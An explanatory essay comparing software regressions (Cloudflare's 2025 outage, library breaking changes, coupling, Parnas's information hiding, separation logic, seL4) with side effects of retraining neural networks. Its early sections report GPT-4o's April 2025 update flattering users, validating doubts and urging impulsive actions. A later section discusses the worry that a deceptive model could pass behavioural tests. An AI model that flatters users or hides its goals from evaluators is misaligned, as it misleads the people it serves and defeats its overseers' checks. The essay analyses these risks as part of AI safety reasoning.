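# Entangled representations in neural networks compared with shared dependencies in software

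## What is a regression, and what is being compared?

In software engineering, a regression is a behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it. (Statisticians use the same word for an unrelated method.) Some regressions appear where the programmer was working and are easy to find. The damaging ones appear far away, when an edit made for one purpose breaks a distant part of the program. Companies that train neural networks, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, run into a similar problem when they train a model further to improve one behaviour and a different behaviour gets worse. Two incidents from 2025, one of each kind, are documented in some detail because each company published an account of what it had got wrong.

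### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out hostile traffic. From about 11:20 UTC on 18 November 2025, visitors to many of its customers' sites saw error pages. In a post-mortem (an engineers' written account of a failure) dated the same day, Cloudflare (2025) traced the errors to a change in database permissions.

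Engineers had made that change at 11:05. It let users of a database see descriptions of some underlying tables that they already had the right to read, and it worked as intended. But an older query elsewhere in the company's systems looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying which of two databases to use. This omission had done no harm while only one database was visible to the query. After the change, the query returned the columns from both, and its output more than doubled.

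Cloudflare used that output to build a file for Bot Management, a product that scores each request by the likelihood that an automated program sent it. A machine-learning model computes the scores from a set of traits, called features, which the file lists. Cloudflare sends a new copy of the file to every machine on its network every few minutes so that detection keeps up with attackers. The software that loads the file reserved memory for at most 200 features, well above the 60 or so in use. The new file exceeded the limit, the code could not handle the error, and the central program that carries customers' traffic crashed. Every step that failed was in ordinary hand-written code, and the machine-learning model played no part.

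Other products went down because they relied on the central program. Many customers could not log in to the dashboard where they manage their settings, because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's check for human visitors, which had also failed. Customers on an older version of the central program saw no errors, but every request received a bot score of zero, so any site with a rule against bots would have blocked large numbers of real visitors.

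An automated test caught the failure at 11:31 and engineers began investigating a minute later, but they were not confident that the file was the trigger until 13:37, about two and a half hours after the change. Part of the delay came from the gradual rollout. Only some of the database machines had the new permissions, so every five minutes the system might produce a good file or a bad one, and the whole network kept recovering and failing in a pattern that looked like an attack. The company's status page, which ran on outside infrastructure with no dependency on Cloudflare, also went down by coincidence, and this strengthened the suspicion of an attack. Once the engineers had identified the file as the trigger, they restored an earlier copy. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30 and every service was normal by 17:06. The post-mortem could then trace the failure from the permission change to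 the line of code that crashed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users immediately complained that it had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with whatever they proposed. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a user who mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told the idea had potential. More seriously, OpenAI said the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

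OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post of 29 April, said that the update was meant to make the model's default personality more intuitive, and that the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. A fuller post on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how OpenAI makes such updates. Engineers start with a model already trained on a large body of text, train it on examples of ideal responses, and then have it write answers to prompts. A set of reward signals rates these answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Each update combines several separate adjustments. The April update included changes to the handling of user feedback, memory and recent data, among others, and added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

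Before release, OpenAI tested the model with standard evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, with safety evaluations aimed mostly at malicious users, and with a small number of ordinary users, who seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the measured results were good. Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, from three employees, that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, people who knew what to look for could see the regression before release, and the failure was partly one of judgement.

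OpenAI hedged its explanation of the cause, which Cloudflare did not need to do in its post-mortem. In OpenAI's "early assessment", each change had looked beneficial by itself but "may have played a part" once combined with the others. The company believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The New York Times more bluntly blamed a single cause, too much weight on the exchanges that users liked. Both explanations describe what went into training, but not what changed inside the model to make it flatter people.

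The repair was also imprecise. OpenAI first edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version of the whole model. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version was also rather sycophantic, but OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. Cloudflare had been able to replace one bad file and leave everything else in place, whereas OpenAI, unless it trained the model again, could only choose between complete models and accept each one's strengths and faults together.

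Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, welcomed the second post, which reminded him of a good outage post-mortem, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug". The two incidents did follow the same steps, since both companies released a change, noticed trouble and went back to an earlier version. Whether the similarity extends further depends on how each change caused the damage, which we need different terms to describe in programs and in networks.

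### What a program consists of

A program is a set of instructions that people write as text and a computer carries out. Large programs have many parts that depend on one another. A shared dependency is a piece of code, data or state that several parts rely on. Cloudflare's feature file was one, since every machine on the network read the same copy. Coupling is the degree to which one part must change, or may fail, when another part changes. Parts can be strongly coupled without anyone suspecting it, as a database permission and the delivery of web pages were at Cloudflare.

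Engineers try to limit coupling by dividing a program into modules. A module is a part that they can change or replace without changing the rest, as long as they keep to its interface, the stated terms on which other parts may use it. Similarly, the maker of a pocket calculator can replace its circuit without users noticing, as long as the keys and display still work the same way. Engineers hope to gain locality, which means that a change affects only a part of the system that they can identify beforehand.

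Cloudflare's central program was divided into modules, including Bot Management, but the interfaces left out or did not enforce some of the conditions that the code depended on. The query worked correctly only if it saw one database, and the loading code worked only if no file listed more than 200 features. A month later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan for preventing further outages, identified two interfaces where the company could have stopped the failure. The code that read the file could have fallen back on safe defaults. Failing that, the central program could have let traffic through when the Bot Management module crashed. Customers would then probably have noticed nothing, and the company would have lost, at worst, some precision in detecting bots.

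Engineers have since added both kinds of protection. Cloudflare (2026) reported in May that a machine receiving an unreadable file would now keep the old one, or let traffic pass if it had none. Configuration changes also reach the network gradually and are automatically reversed if errors rise. These are a company's claims about its own repairs, but they are specific. They show that the coupling ran through points that engineers could identify and weaken without rebuilding the product.

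### What a neural network consists of

A neural network also runs as a program, but the part that people write is short and says little about how the network will behave. It sets out a pattern of arithmetic. The behaviour comes from the weights, which in a modern chatbot are billions of numbers that training has adjusted step by step. The network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. In each layer, a unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum:

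activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, and the result is an activation. The weights stay the same until someone trains the model again, whereas activations differ for every input.

A representation is the pattern of activations a network uses to encode something about its input. For example, researchers at the laboratory Transluce studied a small language model that wrongly answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. They found that some of the strongest activations during the answer usually accompanied dates, the attacks of 11 September or Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe this work in *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website of their book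 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration and remarked that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.

The two writers contrast such networks with Deep Blue, the chess program with which IBM beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could explain every number in it and predict with some confidence what would happen if they changed one. That fairly describes a carefully built program, but software in general is less predictable. Cloudflare's engineers knew precisely what the number 200 meant in their code, but did not foresee that a database permission would cause the file to hit that limit. Knowing what each part means lets engineers explain a failure afterwards, but to predict it they also need to know how the parts connect.

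Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. OpenAI's training on ideal responses is one instance, and its use of reward signals also adjusts the model's existing weights. Neither process has an interface, meaning a stated boundary that the adjustment will stay within. Two behaviours may depend on the same weights or on overlapping directions of activity. Directions must overlap when a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions, a condition called superposition. An update aimed at one behaviour can then change the other, and researchers call the representations entangled.

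The GPT-4o update is an imperfect example of this because its side effect was so closely related to its target. A model rewarded for pleasing people may well flatter them. A later episode shows an effect spreading beyond the condition that developers had trained. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why several generations of its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. The company had trained an optional "Nerdy" personality and had not noticed that the reward signal favoured metaphors about such creatures. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as goblin mentions became more common under those instructions during training, they increased in nearly the same proportion without them.

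OpenAI can sometimes trace a side effect to its source, although here it took several months from the first sighting and relied on comparing many outputs. The case is also imperfect evidence for entanglement. Some of the models' own goblin-filled answers had been included in the examples used for later training, so part of the spread may have happened through this ordinary shared dependency on data rather than through entangled representations.

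### Why regressions bear on the opacity argument

According to the opacity argument, advanced AI is dangerous because we cannot verify a trained system's goals. Those goals come from training, and nobody can yet read them from the system's weights. Behavioural tests cannot verify them either, because a deceptive system might pass. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei borrows a colleague's phrase to contrast such systems with ordinary software, saying they are "grown more than they are built".

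Checking is still difficult. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that auditing models for alignment "is starting to get really hard" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

Regressions matter here because they can cast doubt on earlier test results. Suppose a team has tested a hundred behaviours of a system and then corrects one of them. If the correction can affect only five others, and the team knows which five, it repeats those tests and keeps its earlier results for the rest. If nobody knows how far the correction reaches, all the earlier results are in doubt, and a successful test of the corrected behaviour is little evidence about the others. A team cannot retest everything a chatbot does, because nobody has a complete list of its behaviours. OpenAI's release tests in April 2025 did not cover sycophancy, although the company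 had discussed the risk for some time. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, in a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, describes a general "evaluation gap" in which benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world.

Two easily confused questions follow. The first is whether regressions in networks differ in kind from those in software. Something about trained networks may prevent anyone from confining a change, in a way that has no counterpart even in the worst-organised program. Or networks may just be more tangled than programs, in which case better tools and design could make changes to them as easy to confine. The second is whether any such difference supports the opacity argument. Even a difference in kind might not, because researchers could find a reliable way to read a model's goals directly and then check them after every update,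 however far the update had spread. But a difference of degree might be enough if it were so large that nobody could do the checking in practice.

These cases also involve changes in behaviour, whereas the opacity argument concerns an unnoticed change in what a system wants. ChatGPT's flattery was easy to see, and OpenAI was reversing the update within three days. To use these cases as support, defenders of the argument need to show that an update can alter a system's goals as a side effect, and that the altered system would still pass the tests.

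## How does a change in one part of a program break another part?

When a programmer edits one function, the text of the others stays the same, so if another function then fails, it must have relied on something the edit altered. This may be a library, a variable, an undocumented behavior of the code, the machine's memory or processor time, or a file that two programs share. Some of these dependencies are much harder to spot than others.

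### A library that behaves differently

A library is code written for other programs to use. Applications commonly rely on dozens or hundreds of libraries, and a new version of any of them may break the programs that use it. Some breaks are easy to find because the library's interface has changed. *Byam* (2025), a study of automated repairs, includes a Java project, ChangeSkin, that moved from version 7.4.0 to 8.0.0 of the library spongeapi. The compiler, the tool that translates a program's text into something a computer can run, reported 91 errors in 15 files. Compiler errors of this kind identify what is missing and where the program used it, so the developers had a list of places to repair.

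The interface can also stay the same while the behaviour behind it changes. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke Me?*, collected 100 breaks of this kind in Python and JavaScript projects. One affected a chatbot plugin that runs polls about coffee shops. The plugin chose three candidates at random with a function from lodash, a popular JavaScript library:

```
_.sample(venues, 3)

// lodash 3.10.1:   an array of three random venues
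// lodash 4.17.21:  one random venue; the 3 has no effect
```

JavaScript does not check how many inputs a function receives, so the line still ran after the upgrade. But the plugin now received one venue where it expected an array, stored an empty list of candidates and failed six tests. The error messages named only the test file, not lodash. To repair the plugin, a developer had to discover that `_.sample` no longer returned several items and that a new function, `_.sampleSize`, did.

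This distance between cause and symptom is a common complaint. *BreakGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to generate tests for library updates, cites earlier work in which the distance severely hindered diagnosis even when a test had caught the failure. The distance grows when a program depends on a library indirectly, through another library. A developer may then have to investigate a library they never chose and have never heard of. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of 97 studies, concludes that indirect dependencies are the largest single source of breaks that reach users.

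### State that two functions share

Two functions can also affect each other when one writes a variable that the other reads. Stevens, Myers and Constantine (1974), in *Structured design*, an early and influential paper on dividing programs into modules, give an example from the days when several terminals shared one computer. In modern notation it looks like this:

```
TERMADDR = 7              # the terminal that sends commands

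def READT():              # read a line from the terminal
    return read_line(TERMADDR)

def GETCOMM():            # get the next command
    return READT()

def GETDATA():            # added later: get the next line of data
    global TERMADDR
    TERMADDR = 12         # data come from another terminal
    return READT()
```

GETCOMM works until a programmer adds GETDATA. After GETDATA runs, GETCOMM tries to read commands from terminal 12, where there are none. The programmer has not changed GETCOMM or READT, and GETDATA itself works correctly. If READT had received the terminal's address as an input each time, no function could have changed the address for another, and the problem would not have arisen.

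The paper treats shared variables as especially dangerous because they connect every module that can reach them, whether or not the modules have anything to do with each other. If M modules share N variables, the number of direct paths along which an error could travel is

paths = N × M × (M − 1)

When modules share variables, an error can pass from any module to any other through each variable. A program with three modules and 25 shared variables has 150 of these paths, and one with ten modules and the same variables has 2,250. Most of the paths will never carry an error, since a module may ignore most of the variables it can access. But a programmer who wants to be sure that a change is safe has to rule them out.

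### From weak coupling to strong coupling

Stevens and colleagues used coupling to compare designs. They thought a single index of coupling would be difficult to establish, so they ranked it by several factors, including what passes between two modules.

Data coupling is the weakest form of coupling between modules. One module passes another the values it needs, as when a program calls a square-root function with 9 and receives 3. Everything that connects the two is visible in the call.

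Control coupling, in which one module passes a switch that selects what another module does, is stronger. In the paper's example, a switch called PARSE determines whether GETCOMM returns a command in raw form or already analysed. The switch looks like any other input, so a programmer has to read GETCOMM's code to see which lines will run. The paper recommends splitting GETCOMM into two functions, one for each job, so that the function's name shows which job the caller chose.

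The strongest kind of coupling is a hybrid of data and control, in which one module rewrites another module's code. The computer then executes code that differs from what a programmer reads in the second module, and that module's text may contain no sign of the change.

Coupling also depends on where a connection leads. Modules that call each other by name are more weakly coupled than modules that use each other's internal variables. In the original version of the example, READT uses TERMADDR, a variable that belongs to GETCOMM, and someone editing GETCOMM cannot tell from its code that READT relies on that variable. In the paper's account, a connection is also stronger when it is more obscure, meaning that a programmer has to know more to understand it.

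### Behaviour that nobody promised

A change to a library can break other programs even when the library's interface allows it, because somebody is probably relying on the old behavior. Engineers at Google call this Hyrum's law, after their colleague Hyrum Wright, who had seen the simplest changes to the company's core libraries cause failures in distant systems. Once a library has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever its developers have promised.

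The company's book on software engineering illustrates the law with two lines of Python:

```
for i in {"apple", "banana", "carrot", "durian", "eggplant"}:
    print(i)
```

The braces create a set, a collection with no guaranteed order. The book's example printed durian, carrot, apple, eggplant and banana. A program that happens to need durian first will work, and its author may never notice that it relies on the order. But the language's maintainers have good reasons to change the order. A different order may be faster, and an unpredictable one makes it harder for attackers to choose inputs that slow the program down. If one program sends the set to another computer, the software that receives it may also come to rely on the order.

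Some languages shuffle the order in which a hash table returns its entries so that nobody can rely on it. According to Google, some programmers then used the shuffled order as a crude source of random numbers, and removing the shuffle would now break their code. This kind of coupling is hard to see because the documentation does not describe it. The library's maintainers cannot find it in their own code either, because the code that depends on the shuffle is in other people's programs.

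### Competition for memory and time

Speed is also observable, so users of a fast function may come to depend on it. Parts of a program can also interfere with each other even when neither uses the other.

Suppose a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory runs a search service that needs 8 and a report generator that needs 6. A programmer speeds up the report generator by keeping more data in memory, and it now needs 9. Together the two programs need 17 gigabytes, so the operating system may shut down the search service to free memory. Neither program refers to the other, and both pass their tests when they run alone.

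Timing can cause subtler problems. Suppose a programmer notices the mistake and changes GETDATA to restore TERMADDR after each use. Stevens and colleagues pointed out that this fix is incomplete if GETDATA and GETCOMM can run at the same time, because GETCOMM may read the variable just before GETDATA restores it. If the interval between GETDATA changing the variable and restoring it is very short, the program may work for years. An unrelated change that slows down the reading of data could then lengthen the interval, and commands would start to go missing.

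Concurrency bugs are errors that depend on the order of events in simultaneous processes. They can disappear when programmers look for them, because the tools for observing a program also alter its timing. The change log for version 3.0.41 of the Linux operating system describes a bug that usually appeared within ten minutes on one developer's machine but might never appear with debugging options switched on. Other concurrency bugs corrupt a program's data without visible signs until much later.

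### Links outside the code

Programs also communicate through files, databases and settings. Imagine that a shop's till writes its sales to a file each night and an accounting program reads the second column as the amount. Then the shop starts accepting other currencies:

```
before:   date,amount               after:   date,currency,amount
          2026-10-01,250                     2026-10-01,EUR,250
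```

The accounting program now tries to add up "EUR". Two companies may have written the two programs in different languages, and a programmer who searched the till's code for everything that uses the sales function would not find the accounting program. Cloudflare's outage happened in a similar way. A change to a database permission altered a file, and the software that loaded the file failed.

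A regression can also come from the tools that assemble a program. *Update from Hell* (2026) tests how well AI agents repair failed library updates. It includes failures in package managers, which install libraries, and in lockfiles, which record each library's exact version. In these cases, the program does not install or start, even though its code may be correct.

### How often changes break things

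Even a change meant to remove a fault can add one. Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system that had been in development for twelve years. Between 14.8% and 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and had affected users. For concurrency bugs, the share was 39%. Unfamiliarity with the code seems to have contributed, since developers who had never worked on the relevant files wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes.

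These figures cover both fixes that caused regressions and fixes that only failed to cure the original bug. The blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes a narrower estimate from Capers Jones, a specialist in software measurement. He estimated that roughly 7% of repairs introduce a new defect, rising above 20% in very complex and poorly structured applications. If he is right, the way programmers organise a system greatly affects how safely they can change it. The fix for a regression can also introduce another regression, and *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, examined such cases.

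Studies of library updates have larger samples. Maven Central is a public store of Java libraries, whose developers often follow a convention called semantic versioning. Version numbers have three parts, as in 4.17.21. Developers are supposed to raise the first part when a new version may break existing programs (a major release), the second when they add features (a minor release), and the third when they only repair faults (a patch). Raemaekers, van Deursen and Visser (2017), in *Semantic versioning and impact of breaking changes in the Maven repository*, tested whether users could trust these numbers and found incompatible changes in 30.0% of about 80,000 upgrades up to 2011. Minor releases broke compatibility as often as major ones, at just under 36% each, so the version number was of little help in judging whether an upgrade was safe.

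Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues (2021) repeated the study in *Breaking Bad?* and reached a more favourable conclusion. They suspected that the earlier team had used an unreliable tool and had included many packages that nobody else used as libraries. They examined 119,879 upgrades up to 2018, using a more accurate tool and including only libraries with at least one outside user.

| Kind of release | Share with an incompatible change |
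|---|---|
| Major | 61.8% |
| Minor | 37.9% |
| Patch | 14.6% |
| Early development (before version 1.0) | 26.7% |
| All | 22.0% |

Developers had also become more careful. In 2005, 67.7% of minor and patch releases broke compatibility, but by 2018 only 16.0% did.

An incompatible change can break only the programs that use the changed part. Ochoa and colleagues therefore took a random sample of 15,701 cases in which a program relied on one of these libraries, and used a tool to check whether the library's next version would break the program. It would have in 7.9% of cases. Most programs did not use the parts that had changed, but those that did were very likely to break. The count is fairly reliable for what it measures, since in 345 test cases the tool missed two of the 132 real errors and raised five false alarms.

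However, both teams counted only changes that prevent existing Java programs from linking to the new version, such as removing a function. They would have missed a change like the one in lodash, where the function remains but does something else. Ochoa and colleagues cite Mostafa and others, who looked for changed behaviour and found it in 76.5% of the releases they analysed. The 22.0% is therefore probably a large underestimate of how often a new version could break something, although the 76.5% comes from different libraries.

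Other published figures range from about 15% to 80%, depending on which libraries the researchers chose and what they counted. Some of the disagreement is over what a figure measures. *BreakGuard* cites a paper by Xavier and others as finding that about 15% of library updates introduce breaking changes, but Ochoa and colleagues describe the same paper's 14.78% as a share of individual changes. These are very different claims, because one update can contain hundreds of changes.

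More recent research confirms that version numbers remain an imperfect warning. *Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates* (2026) examines 157 updates that stopped a Java project from compiling. Of these, 91 were major releases, 63 were minor and 3 were patches, so in 42% of cases the version number gave developers no reason to expect a failure. The sample includes only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

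### What the routes have in common

In each of the examples above, an engineer can finish the investigation by naming what carried the effect: `_.sample`, TERMADDR, the order of a set, or the second column of a file. People may not have known about the connection before the failure, but once they find it, they can describe what it does and usually know what to repair.

Finding the change that broke a program can take a long search. In the 100 cases that Chen and colleagues collected, the old and new versions of the library differed by a median of 115,866 lines across 168 files. But a failing test used a median of only five functions from the library, and the update had changed about three of those. The researchers could often narrow the search further by running the test under both versions and comparing what each function returned.

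Memory fits this description less well. The search service failed because memory ran out, but every program on the machine shares that memory, so knowing the route does little to help predict which program will fail next. It is also unclear which program to blame. The report generator took another 3 gigabytes, but the search service's 8 gigabytes also counted toward the total. Engineers can measure how much memory each program uses and give each a fixed limit, so that if the report generator tries to exceed its limit, it fails rather than another program.

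A timing bug may have no single faulty item. Each line of GETCOMM is correct, and GETDATA does restore the variable, but their lines run in the wrong order, and the programmer may never have written down the intended one. Some bugs in the Linux kernel also need particular hardware, so engineers cannot reproduce them on an ordinary test machine. Still, most concurrency bugs that researchers have examined appear reliably once somebody forces a certain order on four or fewer memory accesses, and each access belongs to a line of code. An engineer can therefore usually point to a few lines and a sequence, which is more complicated than pointing to a variable but still specific.

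We should expect some such route in every case, since one part of a program can affect another only through what it calls, reads, writes or uses up. Engineers may not always be able to find it, and these studies are biased evidence on that point. Chen and colleagues accepted only cases with a working repair, and Yin and colleagues sampled bugs that somebody had at least tried to fix, so neither sample would include a failure that engineers gave up on because they could not explain it.

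## What do modules and interfaces guarantee?

Engineers divide programs into modules largely because they would rather prevent a change in one part from affecting others than trace the effect after a failure. But a program with modules and well-documented interfaces can still be very hard to change. A module confines the effects of a change only if its interface hides the thing that changes and something stops other programmers from bypassing that interface.

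### Two designs for one index

The classic argument about what a module should hide is more than fifty years old. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two designs for a small indexing program. The program takes each line of text, moves the first word to the end, and repeats this until every word has been at the front. Then it sorts all the results, so that a reader can find a line by any of its words:

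```
lines:    Moby Dick
          Pride and Prejudice

index:    and Prejudice Pride
          Dick Moby
          Moby Dick
          Prejudice Pride and
          Pride and Prejudice
```

One design has a separate module for each step: reading the lines into memory, listing the shifted versions, sorting them and printing them. A control module runs the others in turn. To save space, the reading module packs four characters into each unit of memory, and the other modules read the characters directly from that memory. Parnas thought most programmers would divide the program roughly this way.

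The other design adds a storage module, and the rest of the program can reach the text only by calling that module's functions. For example, `CHAR(r,w,c)` returns character c of word w in line r. The functions hide how the module packs the characters and whether it keeps them in memory at all. The shifting and sorting modules hide their methods in the same way. Parnas called this principle information hiding. He then listed five decisions that might change later and worked out which modules each change would affect.

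| Decision that changes | Design by steps | Design by information hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Reading | Reading |
| Keeping all lines in memory | Every module | Storage |
| Packing four characters together | Every module | Storage |
| Listing the shifts in an index rather than storing them in full | Shifting, sorting, printing | Shifting |
| Sorting everything once, before printing | Sorting, printing | Sorting |

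Both designs have modules with stated interfaces. But in the design by steps, the memory layout is part of the interface, so changing the layout means changing every module that uses it.

This argument rests on an example, not an experiment. A good programmer could write the whole program in a week or two, and Parnas chose the five changes himself. Other changes would affect more than one module even in his preferred design. For example, `CHAR` requires a word number, so indexing a language written without spaces between words would affect the storage module and everything that calls it. Parnas advised designers to start by listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change and to hide each one in a module, so the protection depends on how well they choose that list.

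He also found a mistake in his own design. The interface of the shifting module specified the order in which the shifts would appear, which no other module needed to know. This ruled out a later version that produced the shifts already in alphabetical order. Leaving the order unspecified would have given the programmers more freedom, at least until other code came to depend on the order anyway, as Hyrum's law predicts.

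Parnas pointed out that the two designs might be identical once assembled into a running program. The boundaries between modules are in the source code that programmers read and edit, and compilers can remove them to make the program faster. A neural network has no equivalent source code for its learned behaviour, so any boundary would have to exist among the weights.

### Ways of enforcing a boundary

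The weakest way to enforce a boundary is by convention. Python programmers begin a name with an underscore to show that it is internal to a module, but the language still lets other modules use it. A convention works as long as people know about it and have no pressing reason to ignore it.

Type checking gives a stronger guarantee. Before a program runs, a type checker rejects code that uses values in forbidden ways, such as by adding a number to a list or calling a function that another module has declared private. Given an accurate description of the newer lodash, it would have rejected `_.sample(venues, 3)`, because the function now takes only one input. But it would have accepted the line that set TERMADDR to 12, because 12 is as valid a number as 7. Some languages, such as C, also let programmers override the types.

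With memory and process isolation, the processor enforces the boundary while the program runs. The operating system gives each running program, or process, its own area of memory. If a process tries to write outside that area, the processor blocks the attempt and the operating system usually shuts the process down. This works for programs written in any language, even by a malicious programmer. But it does not check whether the information that processes send each other makes sense. For example, the accounting program tried to add up "EUR" even though neither program had touched the other's memory.

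The strongest method is formal proof, which shows mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, while tests can only sample the inputs. This ranking is rough, since type checking catches many small errors inside a process that isolation would miss. But a proof can in principle cover any property that can be stated precisely, including locality.

### The frame rule

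Separation logic is a method for proving facts about programs that change data in memory. John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn, Hongseok Yang and Samin Ishtiaq developed it around 2000, building on an older notation by Tony Hoare:

{P} C {Q}

The specification {P} C {Q} means that if P is true before the command C runs, then Q is true when C finishes. In separation logic, it also means that C uses no existing memory except the part that P describes. The logic adds a new way to join two statements, P \* R, which means that P and R are true of separate parts of memory. O'Hearn (2012) calls this the separating conjunction in *A Primer on Separation Logic (and Automatic Program Verification and Analysis)*.

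The frame rule uses both ideas:

```
If       {P} C {Q}           holds,
then     {P * R} C {Q * R}   holds,

where C does not modify the variables of R.
```

In words, if C turns P into Q, and R is true of some other part of memory, then R is still true after C has run. For example, let x ↦ 3 mean that the memory cell at address x contains 3, and let [x] := 4 be the command that puts 4 there. From

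{x ↦ 3} [x] := 4 {x ↦ 4}

the rule lets us conclude

{x ↦ 3 \* y ↦ 3} [x] := 4 {x ↦ 4 \* y ↦ 3}

This could be false if the star were replaced with an ordinary "and", because the addresses x and y might refer to the same cell. Changing the value at one would then change the value at the other.

The condition about variables matters too. Let C be a call to GETDATA, the function from the earlier example that redirected GETCOMM's input, and let R be the statement that TERMADDR is 7. GETDATA broke the program by modifying TERMADDR. The same modification means the rule does not apply, so nobody can use it to prove that GETCOMM will still read from the right terminal.

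The frame rule is an exact statement of locality. P identifies beforehand the part of memory that C can affect, and R can be any statement about the rest. Someone proving something about C does not need to know R or anything else in the program. This is why Reynolds, in *Separation Logic*, calls local reasoning the key to scaling proofs to larger programs.

The rule describes what happens when a command runs, whereas a regression follows an edit to the program. But suppose a programmer replaces C with a faster version and proves that {P} C {Q} also holds for the new version. If the other proofs relied only on that statement about C, they remain valid and need not be repeated. A team that corrects one of a hundred tested behaviours would similarly like to know, without retesting, that the other ninety-nine are still correct.

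These guarantees take work to establish. O'Hearn, Yang and Reynolds (2009) observe that programs often hold several copies of the same address, and that it is difficult to know when none of them points inside a module. They also warn that if the specifications of other procedures mention a module's internal data, a change to those data means rewriting all those specifications. Parnas's design by steps has the same problem, but in code instead of proofs. Chu and Jaffar, in *Local Reasoning on Recursive Data Structures*, note that separation logic does not easily handle data structures that share parts or contain cycles, because these are hard to divide into separate pieces.

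This last difficulty is extreme in neural networks, because behaviours that share weights may leave no separate part of the network for R to describe. Some behaviours may still stay the same after a change, but we would need some other reason to believe that a particular one had.

### What a full proof covers

Process isolation depends on the kernel, the part of an operating system that runs with full access to the machine. A bug there can damage any program. The seL4 kernel is a microkernel, meaning its designers kept it as small as possible. It is one of the most thoroughly verified pieces of software.

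The main proof establishes functional correctness, which means that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes three versions of the kernel: an abstract specification of what it should do, a more detailed specification that a computer could execute, and the C code. The team proved that each of the last two versions was faithful to the one before it. People wrote the proofs, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step.

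A kernel can follow its specification and still be insecure if the specification is wrong. The team therefore also proved properties closer to what users care about, such as that a program cannot change data it has no authority to change. They also showed that the kernel can be set up to keep programs from passing information to each other, although that proof needs extra assumptions about the hardware.

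Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) assumed in the original seL4 proof that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the hardware were correct. Their slides, *seL4 Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, advertised "0 bugs" with an asterisk that led to "conditions apply". By 2014 the team no longer had to assume that the compiler was correct, because they had checked its output. They still assumed that the hardware, the assembly code, the code that starts the kernel and the management of caches (small, fast memories for recently used data) were correct. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the project, says the unverified parts of the kernel may still contain faults despite careful review.

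The proof took a lot of work. The original kernel had 8,700 lines of C, of which the team verified 7,500. Trustworthy Systems puts the proof at 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each verified line of code. Design, documentation, programming and verification together took about 25 person-years, though this includes doing much new research and building new tools. By 2014, after years of changes and additions, the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines.

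The kernel is not very modular. Klein and colleagues report that making it small left its parts highly dependent on one another. So people can prove a tangled program correct if it is small enough and they can specify what it should do. The second condition is a serious obstacle for a chatbot, because nobody has written a specification of good conversation that is precise enough for a proof.

### How far a change could spread

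Most programs have no such proof, but we can still measure how widely a change to one part might spread. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, use a measure called propagation cost. It is the share of ordered pairs of modules, each module paired also with itself, in which a change to one can reach the other. With N modules,

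propagation cost = (pairs in which a change can reach) / N²

Suppose a program has four modules. A uses B, B uses C, and D stands alone. A change to C can affect B directly and A through B, but a change to A cannot affect the others, because none of them uses A. Now suppose a programmer adds a global variable that both C and D read and write.

| Changed module | Modules the change can reach | After adding the variable |
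|---|---|---|
| A | A | A |
| B | A, B | A, B |
| C | A, B, C | A, B, C, D |
| D | D | A, B, C, D |
| Pairs | 7 of 16 (44%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

The programmer has connected only two modules, but a change to D can now affect A, even though the people who wrote A may never have heard of D.

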